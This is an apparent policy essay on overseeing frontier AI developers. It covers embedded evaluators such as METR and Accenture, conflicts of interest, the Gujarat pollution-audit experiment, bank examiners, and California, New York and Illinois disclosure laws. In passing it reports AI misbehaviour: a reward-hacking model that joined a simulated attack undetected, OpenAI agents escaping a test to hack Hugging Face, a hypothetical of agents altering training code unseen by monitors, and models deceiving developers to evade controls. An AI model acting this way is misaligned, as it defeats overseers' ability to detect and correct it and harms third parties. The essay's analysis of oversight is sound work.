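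### Designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues list seven choices that a company and its evaluators must make: what to examine, how to gather information, when to come, how long to stay, what terms to agree on, what to publish, and whom to tell about serious problems.

They would start with the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models have the aims their developer intended. A model known as Hacker-Opus shows why outsiders should test models' aims for themselves. It had learned to chase rewards and was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated tests did not detect that anything was severely wrong with it.

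Evaluators can learn from a company's AI systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues want them to use all three, so that each can expose gaps in the others. But employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is in the room, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Documents also carry a legal risk, because a court may order an evaluator to hand over what it has collected. For example, a court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

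An assessment of fixed length can end while important questions are still open, although it is easy to plan. If each visit also needs the company's consent, the company may invite evaluators when it expects favorable findings. Unannounced visits would solve that problem, but they are hard to arrange where so much of the work is confidential. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer evaluators who stay permanently, as inspectors do at the largest American banks. They admit that long stays can weaken an evaluator's independence, and suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings.

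They recommend that evaluators get whatever access they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. The company would then have to justify any refusal, much as the law on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was meant to require of the Energy Department. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrowly limited redactions and a note of any that affect the conclusions. Even this schedule may be slow, because at Anthropic's current pace a quarter brings nearly as much progress as six months did earlier.

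One option they mention to reassure nervous companies is an exit clause that would let the developer withdraw from the agreement before the evaluators published. This would undo much of the rest, because the company would in effect have its veto back and could use it without objecting to a particular finding.

### After a bad finding

Suppose METR discovers that some of Anthropic's agents can alter training code without any monitor detecting it, and the responsible manager decides to delay the fix. METR could mention this in its next report, perhaps with the details removed, but it has no power to order the fix or stop the agents' work in the meantime.

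Charnock and colleagues propose a sequence of steps for such cases. Each company would name a senior employee who must review the findings and answer for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to another oversight body, such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. The company would publish the recommendations it meant to adopt and a plan for adopting them, and report on its progress. As embedded assessments matured, the worst unresolved cases would go to a government body.

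The value of these steps depends on what the recipient of the complaint has the power to do. Anthropic's trust can choose and remove directors, but replacing directors is a clumsy way to get a monitor repaired. The safety committee at OpenAI can halt a release, but that would not stop agents that work only inside the company. A federal agency would have no licence to suspend. Escalation would still help, since directors could no longer say that nobody had told them.

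The proposal for a public response is probably the most useful part and the easiest to adopt. It resembles the energy secretary's duty to answer the Safety Board's recommendations publicly. At present a company can respond to its evaluators however it likes. White told the Commons committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's November report, and pointed to Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on self-improving AI. In the meantime the company was taking voluntary steps in that direction at its own pace.

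Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all, because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes. Anthropic does have the formal power to end that authority, but Gyges underrates how much using it would hurt the company. If Anthropic expelled METR after a damaging report, customers, recruits and legislators would all want to know why.

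A company could more easily restrict evaluators' access quietly, by answering requests slowly or declaring some subjects out of bounds, as the Energy Department did with the Safety Board. METR's right to comment on redactions would not cover this, because a document that an evaluator never received cannot appear in its report as a redaction. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing how many requests a company had refused or left unanswered.

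An evaluator's strongest remaining threat is to leave and explain why. METR or Apollo could probably do that only once at each company, and would lose the access that made their warning worth hearing. Most evaluators would be tempted to stay and accept somewhat worse terms.

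## Does it matter who chooses and pays the inspector?

An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on a company, even if the company never asks for it. The resulting distortion in reports is hard to measure, because usually nobody knows what an honest report would have contained. In an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers were able to measure the distortion and found that it was very large.

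### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

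The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, picked at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, paying the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

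Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

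The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average effect. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

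Duflo and colleagues made all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI is that certification and compulsory rotation failed while the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The same audit firms behaved differently under different terms, which suggests that asking whether evaluators are honest is not very informative.

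AI risk is much harder to measure than smoke. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading a week later and get roughly the same answer, but a judgement that a model poses a low risk has no agreed answer to compare it with, so nobody could pay evaluators according to their accuracy. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up, for example, depended heavily on the method. An evaluator who wanted to please a company could choose the most flattering reasonable method without inventing anything. A second team could still rerun a sample of the tests or reanalyse the same data, which would at least expose choices that other experts found odd.

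AI evaluators are also scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, so the regulator could remove one without much trouble. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier developer, they all know that removing one for poor work would leave a large gap.

Finally, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because accurate reports exposed them to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An AI evaluator's report has no comparable penalty behind it. Better incentives for evaluators might therefore make their reports more truthful without much changing what the companies do.

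### Bank examiners

Anthropic's chief executive cited banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators. Each of the largest American banks hosts teams of examiners from federal agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and study particular parts of the business in depth. Their agency then gives the bank a confidential rating and a list of problems to fix.

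A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine it, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after the bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and kept the limit in place until 2025. METR has nothing like these powers. It can, however, publish much of what it finds, while bank examiners' findings are mostly secret.

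Even with that authority, examiners can be too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report said that managers watered down findings through layers of vetting and that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said senior officers asked him to take the remark out and he refused.

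The banks had not hired these examiners, so money alone does not explain their deference. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their jobs and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help. They also needed their managers' support when a bank complained of intrusion, and were demoralised when they got too little, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014).

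In 2009 a team of Federal Reserve experts recommended a full examination of a JPMorgan Chase unit. National Review recounts the Federal Reserve inspector general's finding that the New York Fed never carried it out. In 2012 the unit lost about $6 billion on a series of bad trades. JPMorgan's chief executive sat on the New York Fed's board at the time. Demos' *Regulatory Capture New York Fed* points out that private banks have a role in governing the regional reserve banks. The New York Fed's board does not direct examinations, but this arrangement does little to encourage examiners to be tough.

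Carmen Segarra's case suggests the problem outlasted Beim's report. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and she concluded that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded many of their meetings, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. *Here's an Idea*, by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, treats the tapes as proof that the New York Fed's managers had lost track of their priorities. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation, so no trial tested her account.

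This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because Beim interviewed people at one institution after a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked outside the banks. Working inside a bank may have made examiners deferential, or timid managers may have had that effect wherever the examiners worked. Still, the banking record gives little reason to expect that public employment and strong legal powers alone will keep an embedded evaluator tough.

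### METR and its critics

METR needs a company's goodwill more than a bank examiner does, because it has no legal right to inspect the company. Gyges adds that METR is too close to Anthropic socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the same rules.

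Bak-Coleman notes that some billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if an oil company's safety evaluators had the same kind of funding. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. His argument is about whether the public can trust the evaluators, and he does not identify a finding that these ties distorted.

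METR has good answers to some of these concerns. It takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though it uses their models free of charge. Critics know about many of its ties only because it disclosed them. It has also published findings unfavorable to the companies it reviews, including criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

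Most people who understand how companies train frontier models have worked at one of those companies or know many people who do. Excluding all of them would make evaluators look more independent, but the remaining evaluators would be less able to judge what they saw. Barring only people who had worked for the company in the past few years, or who lived with one of its employees, would exclude fewer experts.

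METR's reviews agreed with Anthropic that the risks in question were low, so METR has not yet publicly faced the hardest test, in which a company must choose between its evaluator's judgment and its own plans. METR also did not always want this role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its top priority was the science of evaluation. Its staff are probably better prepared to evaluate a model than to confront a company.

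### When the evaluator is also a business partner

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside, and that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from a pool or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet.

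Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing the evaluation contract far more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main funder. But it also helps other businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on Claude could hurt those sales. In October Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture can arguably meet that standard and still have a good deal to lose by annoying Anthropic.

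### Who decides what counts as independent?

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, a network of evaluation organisations published an open letter with a stricter definition. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
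- Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may make only limited redactions, within a set time.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that they can count on after reaching them.
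- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business. Secure funding is probably the most important of the five conditions, because an evaluator with only the other four protections might still worry about next year's budget. The letter does not specify who would provide the money.

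The forum also has a detailed standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there. METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about current employment, though it disclosed the talks separately. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

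Conflicts can also make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's rival OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists are stricter when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

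Evaluators are writing these rules for themselves. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. The White House Accord does not provide an alternative, since it calls for independent assessment without defining independence, the assessors' qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from tighter rules, but a company could indeed satisfy the accord with an evaluator that had helped design the safeguards it was judging.

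### Taking the choice away from the company

Accreditation is the easiest reform to introduce. An accrediting body could test evaluators' competence, require them to disclose recent jobs and pending offers, and review a sample of their work. Accreditation could start before Illinois begins requiring outside audits in 2028. But Gujarat certified its auditors for years and still got false reports, so accreditation is unlikely to achieve much if companies can choose which accredited firm audits them.

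Under a levy, companies would no longer pay their own evaluators directly. If the six companies that signed the accord split equally the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest, each would pay about $67 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic is already committed to paying in the year from September 2026. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a leading project that provided most of the money for a voluntary fund could threaten to withdraw.

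Companies also must not be able to choose who collects the levy. Before the financial crisis, American lenders could pick their federal regulator by changing their type of charter, and the regulators relied on fees from the lenders they supervised. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the crisis.

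Random assignment stops evaluators from winning business by being lenient, because companies cannot choose their evaluator. It works even with a handful of evaluators, as long as each is competent to assess any of the companies. However, conflicts of interest and the need for specialised skills might leave only one suitable candidate. Evaluators also need months to learn how a developer works, so replacing them every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated audits. Three years might suit AI, with a second evaluator chosen at random to recheck part of the work.

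Government appointment could bring legal powers that none of the other reforms provides. Officials could insist on access and eventually penalise a company that ignored a finding. But the New York Fed's experience shows that appointed examiners still need managers who will back them against a powerful company. Examiners may also lack expertise if public salaries cannot compete with those in industry, and a government that wants its national champion to win may prefer lenient examiners.

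The evidence favours combining these reforms. A public body would assign accredited evaluators, pay them from a compulsory levy and have others recheck a sample of their work. That would probably need legislation. Until then, companies could let somebody other than management choose the evaluator. Since 2002, American law has made the independent directors on a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring its financial auditor. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust could likewise hire and dismiss AI evaluators, so that the managers under review could not quietly replace one they disliked.

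## What do transparency laws make a developer reveal?

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier AI, and the European Union has similar rules for the largest models. All four require a developer to assess its most serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer cannot opt out of these requirements, whereas it can withdraw access it has given evaluators by agreement. None of the three state laws gives an official the power to stop a model.

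### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then adds and how it guards unreleased models against theft. When a company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

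The law covers only catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years.

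New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect in January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's text but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by a levy on the developers. The office can write rules and require further reports, so New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law.

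Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must register from January 2027. From January 2028, they must also have a published framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

The EU's AI Act applies its duties for models with "systemic risk" to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Developers of these models must secure them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model.

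The main contrast, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), is that EU disclosures go to regulators while California's go to the public. A regulator can ask follow-up questions and see material that a company would never publish, but journalists and rival experts can't check disclosures made only to regulators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers covered by the EU rules and make them restrict or withdraw a model.

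| Law | What the public sees | What officials receive | Deadline for incident reports | Models used only inside the company | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | Safety framework; a report on each released model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In the framework and the confidential summaries | $1 million per violation |
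| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers and their owners | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted yearly audit | As in New York, plus the redacted audit | As in New York | As in California | As in New York |
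| EU AI Act and code of practice (duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026) | Summaries, in some cases | Under the code, the full framework and a report on each model; incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Mostly outside the law if the use is purely internal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Models that never leave the company

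The state laws require a public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means letting somebody outside the company use it. A leading project that kept its best system for its own research would not have to tell the public that the system existed.

State officials would have a better chance of finding out. A company's framework has to explain how it manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its monitors. The company must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. For a leading project, these summaries may be the most important documents the laws require.

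The summaries have several weaknesses. They can contain only what the company has chosen to assess. In California the company may replace the three-month schedule with any other "reasonable" one, whereas in New York the state office has to agree to the change. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, so a legislator might never see a warning that an emergency official had read in one. New York's office may pass on both.

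Under SB 53, California might also be entitled to know less about a leading project the more closely it works with the federal government. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities.

The computing threshold could also miss an important model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that developers gradually need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to risk. A project with much better methods than its rivals might build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Growing budgets also push ordinary models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. California's technology department must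 recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

### What a violation costs

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, with $500 million in annual revenue, that is about seventeen and a half hours of revenue. The fine would matter even less to a bigger company. Anthropic's commitments for the year from September 2026 come to about $70.7 billion, or $1 million every seven or eight minutes.

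If the state catches one violation in five, a $1 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000. By Becker's condition for deterrence, it deters only violations worth less than that to the company. Hiding a worrying test result to protect a launch could easily be worth $200 million.

An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the planned maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original $10 million would have been 2% of revenue for the smallest covered company, not far from the EU's maximum of 3%. But the EU's maximum grows with revenue, so a developer with revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

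California's SB 53 limits the fine for each violation, so fines could add up if the state counted many violations. The law does not specify how to count a failure that lasts for months, so a court would probably have to decide.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact. Neither law lets officials reject the statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. A company that never filed would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

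### The first big incident fell outside the law

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. California concluded that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for requiring a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The threshold is high. Developers must report four kinds of incident:

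- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Of the four kinds of incident the law covers, only deception can count without anyone being harmed, and the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A break-in by an agent that does a few million dollars' worth of damage to another company can easily fall outside all four. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so OpenAI would not have had to report the hack under their laws either, despite their shorter deadlines.

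Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking responsible after those incidents, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors. But its request makes it harder for other developers to argue that reporting such incidents is impractical.

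California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to investigate or sue OpenAI. His office opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena on the company by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. These claims concern how OpenAI ran its systems, whereas SB 53's incident rules cover what a company has to report.

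Outsiders have no official count of the incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries until January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Frameworks that a company can rewrite

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't. Such frameworks used to be only promises. But according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain what they do. Two companies could both obey it even if one accepted ten times as much risk as the other. Developers may even benefit from writing vague frameworks, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken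 a vague rule.

A company can also change its framework at any time without government approval. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but no official has to find the justification convincing. The company could therefore relax a limit, start using a model internally the next day and tell the public a month later. If it released the model, outsiders would get an earlier clue from the accompanying report.

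Some companies also separate their legal duties from their larger promises. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it rewrote that policy and dropped an unconditional promise. Earlier versions had said the company would pause if its protections fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did.

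OpenAI's framework of April 2025 explicitly allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects people much less once it is available elsewhere.

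Several companies with such clauses could weaken their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose each starts with safeguards that stop 99% of attempts at misuse. One company drops to 90%, a second responds by dropping to 92%, and a third then cites both to justify lowering its own. Each step might be defensible, but customers of all three would end up with much weaker protection. A promise to stay above the worst rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.

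SB 53 does not forbid these clauses. A company that used one would still be following its framework, so it could argue that it had made no modification and that the law did not require it to give the public a justification. OpenAI's promise to announce any use of its clause is therefore important, because outsiders might not learn of it otherwise. Anthropic's revision is the clearest example of a company acting on the same reasoning, but it changed its general policy, and a developer that can do that has little need for an exception.

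A leading project would struggle to invoke such a clause honestly, because no rival would have released anything comparable. It could still point to a foreign competitor it believed was close, and outsiders would find that claim hard to check.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require an outside auditor to check whether a company follows its framework. The auditor will see unredacted documents, examine the company's internal controls and report any material failure to comply. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records that New York's earlier drafts also required audits, but the final law does not.

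However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The act forbids payment that depends on the result, and it bars an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other. It does not define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether a partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic counts. The developer also makes the redactions, and it only has to send the state the redacted version. Above all, the auditor will measure the developer against rules that the developer wrote. An audit could expose a developer that ignored a strict framework, but it would produce little criticism of one that faithfully followed a weak framework.

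### The employees who would have to speak up

California's law doesn't require audits, so it depends heavily on insiders. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expects enforcement to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". This is alarm oversight, which responds to reports of problems instead of routinely checking for them, and companies have ways to suppress those reports.

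In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

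OpenAI apparently never had to take anyone's shares, because the threat was enough to keep former staff quiet. The secrecy clause also kept outsiders from learning why they were quiet. Kokotajlo and others then campaigned for legal protection.

SB 53 would now forbid some contracts of this kind. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It also may not punish the employee for making such a report. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share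 reports with directors every quarter.

The law's weak point is that its whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who trains models and notices that somebody has switched off a monitor might not qualify. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and a developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

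The list of people an employee may safely tell is also short, and it excludes journalists and outside evaluators. An employee who confided in METR's team at Anthropic would need legal protection from another source. That weakens embedded evaluation, since frank conversations with staff are one of its main advantages.

California's act already requires an anonymous whistleblower channel with monthly updates, in almost the same words as the Illinois law, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) credits Illinois with going further by requiring one. California's act also has rules on the burden of proof and legal fees that the Illinois section lacks, so its protection may be stronger. New York's law has no whistleblower section.

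A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff and contractors across the industry who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or substantial dangers to the public. Employees could complain to the Labor Department, then go to court if the department took too long. They could win back their jobs and receive twice their lost pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away.

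Even with good legal protection, people may not speak up. A lawsuit can restore a salary, but it can't easily repair a reputation in a small industry or make up for shares that lose value because of the disclosure. The best protection may be a worker's ability to find another job. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers are so scarce that they are society's first and last line of defence. It recommends that they elect a representative to the board or form councils that managers must consult. But it concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release and that companies replace those who resign.

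In July 2026 employees of several frontier companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains 1,134 names as of 28 July, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

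Signing was hardly an act of defiance, at least at Anthropic, because such senior people were on the list. Yet 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may simply value their privacy, but others may have worried about their managers or future employers. If so many people withheld their names from a statement that some of their own leaders had signed, even fewer would openly accuse their company of breaking the law. The list also shows that concern about the frontier is common among the staff, so an employee who is thinking of reporting something might expect colleagues to be sympathetic.

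### Does publicity restrain a developer?

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. Disclosure lets them learn which risks are real and which protections work before they write detailed standards. Of the report's thirteen authors, one now works for Anthropic and another for the California office that receives the incident reports, which gives them expertise but also some stake in the approach.

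Disclosure can also help in the meantime. Businesses choosing a model can compare frameworks, insurers can charge more to developers with poor ones, and journalists can compare what a company promised with what it did. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes a reassuring account must be able to defend it as reasonable. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic might also sue over a misleading safety report under securities law, where damages can far exceed $1 million.

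Publicity can have an effect quickly, as it did in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) recounts that other AI companies then disclosed their own incidents. Within about four months, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from its home state, and California was considering much stronger rules.

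SB 53 did not require the initial disclosure. OpenAI would have struggled to keep the break-in secret for long because the victim, Hugging Face, was a separate company with good reason to find out what had happened. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no outside victim, and the law would still not have required a report.

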